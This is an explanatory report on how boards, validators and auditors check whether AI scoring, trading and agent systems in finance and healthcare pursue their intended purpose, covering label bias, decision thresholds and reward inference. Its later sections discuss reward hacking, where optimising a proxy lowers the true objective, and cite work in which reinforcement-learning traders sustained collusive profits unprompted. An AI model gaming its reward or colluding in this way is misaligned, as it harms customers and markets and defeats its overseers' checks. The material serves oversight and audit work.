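# Board Oversight and Audit of AI Objectives in Banks, Insurers and Healthcare Institutions

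## What an AI system's objective is, and who answers for it

Banks, insurers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score people and transactions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks with little human direction. Each system works towards a measurable target, which developers set when they train it or users set when they instruct it. The target might be the likelihood of a loan default, a trading profit, or an answer that human raters preferred. It is rarely the same as the institution's purpose, so directors, managers and auditors have to establish whether the target is a fair substitute for what they want and whether the finished system works towards it. Their methods come largely from model risk management, which banks use to check their statistical models, with additions from insurance and health regulation and, more recently, from AI safety research.

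People can give different answers about what an AI system's objective is and all be right, because they use the word "objective" in different senses. Take, for example, a model that a bank uses to screen card payments. Each time a customer pays, the model receives the amount, the merchant, the place, the time and the customer's recent spending, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank declines the payment if the score is above a certain level. If asked what the model optimises for, a director would probably say that it stops fraud. The data scientist who built it would point to a formula computed over several years of past payments. Someone who watched the model for a month without knowing how it was built might conclude that it stops payments that look unlike the customer's usual ones.

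The director is describing the *institutional purpose*, which is what the institution wants the system to achieve, within the law and its duties to customers or patients. For the fraud model, that means keeping losses down without turning away honest customers, or turning away some groups of them more than others. The data scientist is describing the *specified objective*, which is whatever the developers and users have written into the system, including its training target, its constraints, the score at which it acts and any instructions. The observer is describing the *pursued objective*, which is the end the trained system's behaviour actually serves, including in conditions nobody tested. This last term describes a pattern in behaviour, as when we say a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, and does not imply that software has desires.

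The difference between the purpose and the specified objective can be called the specification gap. For example, the fraud model's formula may count every payment equally, so that missing a £5 fraud is penalised as heavily as missing a £5,000 one, although the bank and its customers consider the larger fraud worse. The difference between the specified objective and the pursued objective is a behaviour gap. Suppose the model has learned to detect spending that departs from a customer's habits, and scored well because such spending mostly coincided with fraud in the training data. If a customer then moves abroad, or a pandemic changes everyone's shopping in a fortnight, the model declines many honest payments because they depart from those habits.

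Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, drew nearly the same distinction in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech about trading algorithms. He separated model misspecification, where people gave the model an objective that turns out to be mistaken, from model failure, where the model does not do what they asked. His notion of failure is wider than the behaviour gap. It includes, for example, an image classifier that labelled a panda as a gibbon after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier made an error, but it had hardly acquired another goal. The difference between an error and a changed goal matters for oversight because scattered errors show up in an error rate, whereas a model that consistently pursues something other than the intended objective may not raise the error rate until conditions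 change.

The two gaps also call for different work. People who know the system's purpose can notice that a formula was badly chosen, but testing the model more thoroughly against that formula will not correct the choice. The behaviour gap has to be checked with evidence about the trained system, because even a careful reading of the formula cannot show how the system behaves.

### Where the specified objective sits

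In a scoring model such as the fraud model, the specified objective lies in the label, the loss function and the decision threshold. The label is the outcome that developers train the model to predict: here y = 1 if the bank later recorded the payment as fraudulent, and y = 0 otherwise. Already this is a proxy, since a fraud that nobody reported enters the data as an honest payment. The loss function turns each prediction into a penalty. A common choice is the cross-entropy,

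L(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the score and log the natural logarithm. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; the same score on an honest payment costs about 0.02. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the average penalty falls.

After a fraud model is trained, someone at the bank chooses the score above which the system declines payments. That threshold might be 0.9 or 0.6, depending on how the bank weighs a missed fraud against a blocked honest payment. Moving the threshold changes which customers the bank turns away without changing the model's parameters, so a review of the trained model alone will miss part of the system's objective. Credit models work the same way, with default in place of fraud.

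A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the results of its own actions instead of from labelled examples. Its specified objective is chiefly a reward function, a formula that scores each step. For a trading agent a simple version is

r = profit − λ × risk,

and training favours the course of action with the highest expected total of r over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The number λ sets how much profit must compensate for a unit of risk. A developer who halves it has raised the desk's appetite for risk, whether or not anyone on the risk committee heard about it. That is a good reason to accept the proposal of Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, that firms review a reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy. Their paper also shows how much a profit-based reward can leave out. It cites theoretical and simulation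 work by Dou and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning traders sustained collusive profits without any agreement or instruction to collude.

Some reward functions cannot be read as a formula. Hall imagined a trading agent called Val that begins as a simulation of the market, trained on past prices and economic data. To make it trade, its developers must add its own profit and loss, risk metrics and limits at which it stops. They might then tune it by showing a human evaluator two alternatives at a time and adjusting the reward towards the preferred one. Hall observed that this helps with the difficulty of specifying a reward but produces a reward function that is "unknown". The specified objective is then partly a record of people's choices, and nobody can check it against the purpose line by line. Hall was describing a possible future. As he understood it, firms were more cautious in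 practice, using deep learning to look for trading signals and then putting those signals into more traditional and predictable algorithms. The live system's objective is easier to inspect under that arrangement.

A language-model agent is a system that plans and acts by generating text, including commands to other software. At least two parties contribute to its specified objective. The vendor trains the underlying model, first to predict text and then, through human ratings and other rewards, to give certain kinds of answers. The institution adds written instructions, connects the model to its tools and data, and decides what the agent may do without approval. A bank can quickly read its own instructions, but it usually cannot inspect the vendor's training, which affects how the model interprets those instructions and what it does in situations they don't cover.

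An institution can depend less on an agent's objective by limiting what the agent produces. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, gives an example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international bank whose existing systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day built an agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules for catching them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025.

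Reviewing a proposed rule works better than reviewing an agent's reasoning, because analysts can run the rule on past payments and count how many it would have stopped. But the case study doesn't report how many honest payments were blocked, so its evidence covers only the part of the system's purpose that is easiest to measure.

### Who answers for it

Regulated financial institutions commonly divide responsibility for a risk among *three lines*: the business that owns the risk, the risk and compliance functions that challenge it, and internal audit, which examines both. For the card-fraud model, the business owner might be the head of card payments. The owner defines the system's purpose, bears the consequences of its results and often sets the threshold. The developer, who may work for the owner, a central data team or a vendor, chooses the data, label and loss function and documents those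 choices. The owner and any in-house developer normally belong to the first line.

A validator who did not build the model then reviews whether it is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. Validators usually work in the second line, within a risk function that also writes the policy, keeps the model inventory and decides how much scrutiny each model needs. At this stage, bank supervisors look for *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Internal audit checks whether the owner, developer and validator followed the policy and whether the policy is adequate, normally without validating the model again. It reports to the board or its audit committee.

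Senior managers run these arrangements and answer for them. The board sets strategy and the limits of acceptable risk, and holds the managers to both. Few boards will ever see, or need to see, a loss function. The supervisor, a public authority outside the institution, examines whether all this works. It does not usually approve a fraud model, and the institution remains responsible for the model even after an examination.

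Under this division of labour, the behaviour gap is easier to deal with than the specification gap. Testing a trained system is clearly a validator's job, but the choice of label can be mistaken for a technical detail. The developer chooses the label, the owner assumes that "fraud" means fraud, and a validator who measures only how well the scores predict the label will find nothing wrong. Sometimes nobody has stated the system's purpose. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published examples of good and bad practice in October 2026. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the regulator was particularly critical of firms that deploy AI without first establishing the consumer need it should meet. Such firms have no stated purpose to compare the specified objective with.

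UK officials have consistently held managers responsible for AI systems. Hall said in 2024 that "the buck stops with the manager". Managers often understand a complex model through a simplified account of it, so their most likely excuse is that they were surprised when the model departed from that account. Hall rejected this excuse, arguing that a manager who picks a complex model over a simple one has chosen the difference between them and is responsible for whatever that difference causes. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports that he gave this as the regulators' position and applied it to breaches of the rules as well as to losses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also held senior managers personally responsible for AI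 systems.

This kind of responsibility is easier to assign than to carry out. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers that having a human in the loop for every action of an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A manager will then answer for thousands of actions that no person approved. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026 and, according to Legal 500, argued that delegation is nothing new and neither is "principal-agent misalignment", the tendency of someone who acts for another to serve different ends. The comparison is fair up to a point, since no head of trading watches every trade. Banks manage traders with limits, bonuses and the threat of dismissal, but only the limits carry over to software. In place of the other two, the manager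 needs evidence about the system's objective, both before deployment and whenever the system changes.

It is unclear how many firms have arrangements for producing such evidence. Aldridge and Krawciw found that, of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in their regulatory filings, 24 reported a formal governance policy. The true number could be higher, since some firms may have a policy they did not mention. The paper also includes a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for agents, but the respondents were self-selected, so the result deserves little weight.

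Hospital models have the same technical parts as those in finance, but hospitals organise responsibility for them differently. A model that predicts which patients will return within thirty days has a label, a loss function and a threshold, like any other scoring model. Its purpose, though, is to benefit the patient, and its output normally goes to a clinician, who makes the decision and carries a professional responsibility for it that no bank analyst has. US hospital rules make the board, which they call the governing body, legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital, and the medical staff answer to the board for the quality of care. The three lines are customary in finance, but a hospital is more likely to have a model reviewed by a committee of clinicians, informatics specialists and administrators, some of whom will also use it.

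### How widely institutions use these systems

The best recent official figures on AI use in finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys it runs with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022. Part of the latest rise may be due to changes in the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions. Use is also concentrated, with the top ten respondents accounting for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

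Agents have spread quickly, but with limited autonomy. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Reliance on third parties is a more immediate problem than agent autonomy. Third parties supplied 53% of the highly material systems, and 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for these systems.

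These percentages depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Larger firms had adopted it at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. The 86% is best read as describing the firms that took part.

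The UK totals combine insurers with banks and other firms. The FSB's international report describes insurers' use of AI only qualitatively. It says they are gradually replacing or supplementing rule-based systems with AI in underwriting, claims handling, customer segmentation and fraud detection, at a pace that varies by country. One large insurer in the report receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Its system now drafts each assessment in roughly 45 seconds for underwriters to review, compared with one to three business days previously.

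*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means statistical or machine-learning tools that classify patients or give them a risk score, for instance for readmission or a missed appointment. The survey had a response rate of 51%, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports an analysis of the same 2024 survey, which found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

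## How the target a model is given departs from its purpose

The specification gap can arise when a developer chooses the label or the loss function, or when someone decides how the institution will respond to each score. The card-fraud model is an example of what can be lost at each step.

### From a purpose to a decision

The fraud model's label misses fraud that nobody reports and wrongly includes honest payments that customers later dispute. It also arrives late, since a customer may take weeks to report a fraud. Many declined payments never get a label, because the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was honest unless the customer gets in touch. Each new version of the model therefore learns mostly from payments that an earlier version approved.

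The loss function is averaged over all payments, and because fraud is rare, honest payments dominate the average. Developers often respond by giving fraud cases extra weight. This can be sensible, but it changes the meaning of the score. If each fraud counts twenty times as much as an honest payment, a payment with a true fraud probability of 2% will get a score of about 29%. A colleague who reads that score as a probability will think the payment is far riskier than it is.

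The last step turns the score into an action. A bank that suspects fraud can decline the payment, ask the customer to confirm it, or let it through and watch the account. The score estimates how likely fraud is, but choosing the best response also requires knowing how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which the score doesn't measure.

### The price of a false decline

A bank can calculate its threshold once it has put a price on both mistakes. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FN the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of declining an honest payment (a false positive). Approving the payment costs p × c_FN on average, and declining it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Declining is cheaper when

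p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank £100. If a false decline costs £5, the bank should decline any payment with a fraud probability above 4.8%. If a false decline costs £40, the threshold rises to 28.6%. Now suppose a hundred payments each have a 15% chance of fraud, so about 85 of them are honest. Using the same model, the bank blocks all hundred if a false decline costs £5 and approves them all if it costs £40.

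The formula assumes that the score is a true probability. If developers have already weighted fraud twenty to one in training, and the bank then applies the 4.8% threshold to the resulting scores, it counts the same costs twice. It will decline payments whose real chance of being fraudulent is as low as one in four hundred. The formula also assumes that the costs of each kind of error are the same for every payment. If a false decline costs £10 and a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, the right threshold is 67% for a £5 payment and 0.2% for a £5,000 one. Using a single threshold for both is a compromise that somebody should choose deliberately.

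A reviewer can also infer the cost ratio from the threshold, since a threshold t implies that c_FP / c_FN = t / (1 − t). A bank that declines payments only when the fraud score is above 0.9 is acting as if a false decline were nine times as costly as a missed fraud. If nobody at the bank would defend that ratio, either the threshold is wrong or the scores are not probabilities.

Aldridge and Krawciw argue that banks rarely estimate c_FP, the cost of declining an honest payment, as carefully as c_FN, the cost of missing a fraud. Fraud losses appear on a loss statement. A customer whose honest payment is declined may start using another bank's card, but that lost business is spread over years and hard to separate from other reasons for leaving. The paper offers no data on how far banks underestimate c_FP, but its reasoning is plausible. Setting c_FP too low makes the threshold for declining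 payments too low, so the bank turns away too many honest customers while its fraud figures improve.

Their remedy is to review the ratio of the two costs, which they regard as the fraud model's real reward function. Before deployment and at each retraining, the bank would write down the two costs or their ratio, and a unit separate from the team responsible for the model's accuracy figures would approve what was written. The bank would also keep separate version histories for the ratio and the model, so that a change in the ratio is recognized as a change of policy rather than a routine update.

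The review would also check which customers receive the false declines. Spending patterns or location can stand in for ethnicity, and a model tuned only to reduce missed fraud may decline more honest payments from particular groups. The evidence that Aldridge and Krawciw cite for this comes from lending. In US mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues found that machine-learning models increased disparities between and within racial and ethnic groups compared with a traditional model. Bartlett and colleagues found that algorithmic lenders had smaller racial disparities in interest rates than traditional lenders, but had not eliminated them. Neither study concerned fraud, so applying their findings to declined payments is an inference that each bank would have to test on its own customers.

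An approved ratio can still be wrong. A bank could estimate part of c_FP by comparing how much customers spend after a false decline with the spending of similar customers who had none. This estimate would include the bank's lost business but omit most of the harm to a traveller whose card fails at a hotel desk and who keeps the account anyway. Whoever approves the ratio has to decide whether to count such harm, and cannot determine that from the loss statement.

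### Cost of care as a proxy for need

A poor choice of label can do more damage than a poor threshold and can be harder to notice. The standard example is from US care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to offer them to. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs and training target as well as its predictions, which is unusual for outside researchers.

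The study's main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

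The algorithm accurately predicted its label, which was cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $35,541 and $34,059 respectively in the top 5% of predicted risk. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Costs were similar despite this because health care providers spent less on Black patients, $1,801 less each year than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers linked this gap to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treated Black patients when they did get it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed compared with White patients.

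To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% measures the bias and comes from this simulation, not from a retrained model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label by training three models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1%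 of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

Doctors' judgement corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, while selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch a bad label will probably find that they catch some individual cases but miss the pattern.

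Cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and the industry normally predicted cost. Whether the label departed from the purpose depends on what a health system had said the purpose was. But Obermeyer and colleagues pointed out that these programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that only wanted to save money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from nearly 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. With that label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

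Later work has mostly examined how an institution could have noticed the problem sooner. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the algorithm, because cost is reliable and well measured, so the check has to examine the label itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks reviewers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a statistical method called AEquity on 1,024 patient records, 3% of the available data. It reports that the method can identify the least biased of three candidate labels even with this small sample, which would let a hospital compare labels before building a model.

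In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using synthetic data that the original team had released. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the recorded average of 1.36, but the predictions were wrong in all five of the main groups. The score under-predicted by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier diagnoses, who made up about a third of the data, and over-predicted in the four healthier groups.

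In these data, the score understated illness in one group for Black and White patients alike, but 49% of Black patients were in that group, compared with 33% of White patients. Within the group, the score also understated Black patients' illness more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues then compared two models that differed only in their label. Training on health instead of cost greatly reduced the racial gap but left a small overall gap of 0.13 of a condition. The cost label also overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 of a condition, an error that a check confined to race would have missed. Because the data are synthetic, the exact sizes apply to the released file and may not match the original patients.

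### Three ways to rank the same borrowers

In the health case, most people would agree on the better label after seeing the evidence. The choice is harder in lending, because a bank may have several legitimate purposes that favour different applicants. Suppose three people each ask to borrow £10,000 for a year and the bank can fund only one. The figures below are invented. They are based on a £5,000 loss if a borrower defaults, and they exclude funding and administrative costs.

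| Applicant | Chance of default | Interest rate | Expected profit | Other offers of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2% | 6% | £488 | Several |
| Ben | 6% | 14% | £1,016 | One |
| Carla | 15% | 14% | £440 | None |

A model that ranks loan applicants from least to most likely to default puts Anna first. A model that ranks them by expected profit puts Ben first, because his higher interest rate more than makes up for his higher risk. If the bank wants to widen access to credit, Carla comes first, because she has nowhere else to borrow and the bank still expects to make money on her loan. All three rankings can use the same accurate default probabilities, so validating those probabilities cannot show which ranking the bank should use.

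Fairness between groups creates a similar conflict. In *The Right Questions To Ask About AI in the Boardroom*, Petro (2025), writing as a bank director, describes a model that picks small-business loan applications for fast-track review. In his account, who benefits depends on which kind of fairness the bank chooses. Making a score mean the same thing for every group favours borrowers with long credit histories. Spreading mistakes evenly across groups gives more first-time and minority owners access but increases defaults. Treating applicants with similar files alike disadvantages those with thin files, even if they would repay.

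The first two aims conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a lender whose model correctly gives every applicant a default probability of either 5% or 20%, and which refuses everyone at 20%. In one group of a hundred applicants, 20 get the higher score; in another, 60 do. The first group contains about 92 people who would repay, and the lender refuses 16 of them, or 17%. The second contains about 86 such people, and the lender refuses 48, or 56%. A given score indicates the same default risk in both groups, yet people who would repay are about three times as likely to be refused in the second. Modenesi and colleagues note that scores calibrated within groups cannot usually have equal error rates across them unless the groups have the same underlying rate of the predicted outcome or prediction is perfect.

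Petro wants the board to settle such trade-offs openly in its risk appetite statement. If it doesn't, he warns, the choice will depend on the data scientists' tools, the vendor's default settings or a team with growth targets. His article is one director's opinion, but the choice seems unavoidable, since a lender with more applicants than money has to rank them somehow.

### When a better label is not enough

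Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases "are fixable", and the 84% reduction supports this in their case. But searching for better data can close the specification gap only if someone has recorded a measure closer to the model's purpose. Modenesi and colleagues observe that an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in the outcome itself. Their own analysis was possible only because the files also contained a measure of illness.

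Even the measure of illness is imperfect, because doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose. A patient who struggles to get an appointment may look healthier than she is. Among the main groups in the 2026 re-analysis, the score over-predicted most for patients with higher past costs but no routine laboratory tests, predicting 0.92 conditions when their records showed 0.20. A count of recorded diagnoses cannot show whether those patients were healthy or had conditions that nobody had tested for.

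For some purposes, no record contains the right outcome. A care-management programme is meant for the patients it would help most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so no record shows how much each patient benefits. A randomised trial could estimate the average benefit for different kinds of patient. Similarly, a bank could approve a small random sample of the payments or loans it would normally refuse and see how they turn out. Institutions can obtain some of the missing information this way, but many will decide that a trial or some bad loans would cost too much.

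Even if a bank's records showed exactly how many honest customers it turned away and what happened to them, the bank would still have to decide how much of their inconvenience to count as equal to a pound of fraud. The combined health and cost label raises the same problem, because whoever builds it must decide how many dollars of predicted spending should count as much as one more chronic illness.

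## Checking the objective of a scoring or trading model

A bank that has decided what its fraud model is for, and what cost to assign to the model's mistakes, still has to check whether the model it runs reflects those decisions. What it can learn depends on what its reviewers can access. Some see only documents and code. Others also have records of past scores and later outcomes, or can run the model on inputs they choose.

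### Documents, code and the threshold

The easiest check is to read how the developers defined the label, the loss function, the constraints and the threshold. For a fraud model, the reviewer would want to know how long the bank waits for a customer to report fraud before it labels the payment honest, whether the loss gives fraud cases extra weight, and which rules are applied after the model scores the payment. If one of those rules exempts premium customers from declines, part of the system's objective lies outside the model. The reviewer should read the code as well as the documents, because developers often change the code without updating the documents.

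This check can establish a scoring model's specified objective almost completely, but it can't show whether staff recorded the labels as the definition requires or what the model learned from those labels.

The reviewer can also use the cost formula to calculate the relative costs implied by an existing threshold. For example, a bank that declines payments with a fraud probability above 5% is treating a missed fraud as 19 times as costly as a false decline. If nobody documented the threshold, the reviewer can usually find it by sorting past payments by score and seeing where the declines begin.

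Even if the scores are true probabilities, the ratio means little unless someone chose the threshold by weighing costs. If staff can phone 500 customers a day, the bank may instead set the threshold to produce 500 alerts a day, and the ratio of 19 then reflects staff capacity.

### Outcomes other than the label

A score is calibrated to an outcome if, among payments scored at 2%, about 2% have that outcome. Validators routinely test calibration against the training label. Testing it against a different outcome can expose a bad label. Obermeyer and colleagues found this way that patients with equal cost scores were not equally ill.

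Suppose a bank labels a payment as fraud when the customer reports it, and older customers report fraud less often. Among payments that the model gives a 2% chance of fraud, customers in every age group report 2% as fraud, so the model passes its usual validation. Investigators then examine a random sample of these payments and find fraud in 2% of those by younger customers and 5% of those by older ones. The model has learned to predict reports, so it underestimates fraud against older customers.

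These figures are invented, but they show roughly how much work is involved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 5%, the investigators would need to examine about 600 payments in each group. They also have to choose the second outcome, which may have its own faults, and they learn little about payments the bank declined.

### Running the model on chosen inputs

A reviewer who can run the model can change one input and keep the others fixed. If a payment's score rises from 0.02 to 0.40 when only the country changes, the change of country caused the increase in that case. The reviewer can also test for the behaviour gap directly, by collecting honest payments that depart from a customer's habits and frauds that fit those habits. A model that scores the honest payments high and the frauds low is detecting unusual spending more than fraud.

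Changing inputs one at a time misses effects that appear only in combination, and it can produce unrealistic payments, such as one made in Japan in Danish kroner. Stress tests change many inputs together, for example by using data from a pandemic or from customers who have just moved abroad. They can show that a model fails in the conditions tested, but passing them doesn't show that it will work in conditions nobody thought to test.

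Aldridge and Krawciw propose a similar check for trading models. The reviewer re-runs an agent's past decisions with different trading costs, holding everything else fixed, and measures how much the decisions change. This requires a sandbox but no access to the model's weights. In their synthetic example, an agent became six times as reactive to costs while every position stayed within the desk's limit. They note that such a change may not reduce profits, so checking positions against the limit and reviewing profits may not reveal it. A rougher version needs only a record of costs and decisions.

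### What feature attribution explains

Many institutions explain their models with feature-attribution methods, which divide an output among the inputs. The best known is SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For a payment x, SHAP breaks down the score as

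f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the average score over a reference set of payments and each other φ is one input's share. If the average is 0.01 and a payment scores 0.62, the method might credit 0.38 to an unfamiliar country, 0.19 to the amount and 0.04 to the hour.

SHAP computes each input's share of a score from the trained model and reference data, without using the training label or the loss function. Two models that compute the same function would therefore get the same explanation, even if they were trained on different labels. A hospital might find that past admissions account for most of a patient's score whether the developers trained the model to predict illness or cost. SHAP can still help an analyst notice that postcode has a large effect on credit scores, though the shares depend on the reference data and on how the analyst treats correlated inputs.

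### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reviewers will find it hard to infer a trading agent's reward from its trades, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified this as the main difficulty in extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which always fits because it makes every way of acting equally good.

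Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting situation.

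Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how far different kinds of data can narrow down the reward. They point out that several rewards may fit even infinite data, which matters only if those rewards would lead to different results in the intended use. They add that rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the environment can change arbitrarily without affecting behaviour. Much the same applies to events that could happen but didn't occur during validation.

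Imagine two trading agents that decide each day whether to hold a position or stay out. One developer uses the day's full profit or loss as the reward. The other caps losses in the reward at £2 million a day, perhaps to stop extreme values from destabilising training. In validation, the position never gains or loses more than £1 million in a day. Staying out always earns zero.

| Conditions | Possible results of holding | Average full reward | Average capped reward | Best decision |
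|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, good signal | 60% gain £1m, 40% lose £1m | +£0.2m | +£0.2m | Both hold |
| Validation, bad signal | 40% gain £1m, 60% lose £1m | −£0.2m | −£0.2m | Both stay out |
| Stress | 80% gain £1m, 20% lose £10m | −£1.2m | +£0.4m | Only the capped agent holds |

More validation data of the same kind could not distinguish these rewards, because they are equal on every such day. A stress test with a possible £10 million loss would distinguish them, and so would reading the line of code that sets the cap. The example assumes that each agent takes the best action for its reward. But an agent trained only on quiet days has never experienced a £10 million loss, and in a crisis it might do something that is not the best action under either reward.

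Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices, they solve this by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A stress test is a modest step towards the second option.

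### When a proxy reward can be gamed

The capped reward is a good proxy for profit until losses grow. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. Let a policy π be a complete rule for choosing actions, and J(π) the total reward it can expect to earn. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

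J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy but worsens the objective it stands for. If a fraud model is rewarded only for preventing fraud losses, π′ could be a policy of declining every payment.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. If its reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it omits the kitchen. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, depending on the combined value of what it omits.

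Such cases are possible because the robot has only a few options. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. This supports restricting an agent to a short list of approved strategies, although the bank would still have to check its proxy against that list.

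By this standard, almost any reward a bank writes will be hackable. The standard is arguably too strict, as the paper acknowledges, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never find the only harmful policy. But the paper also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A bank that validates an early version of an agent could therefore see both rewards improving and wrongly conclude that further training is safe.

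Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. A bank could use its existing system as the base policy and compare the new model with it on the best available measure of what the model is meant to achieve. A correlation in the old system's data is not enough, because it may not hold once the new model makes different decisions.

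### Collusion without instruction

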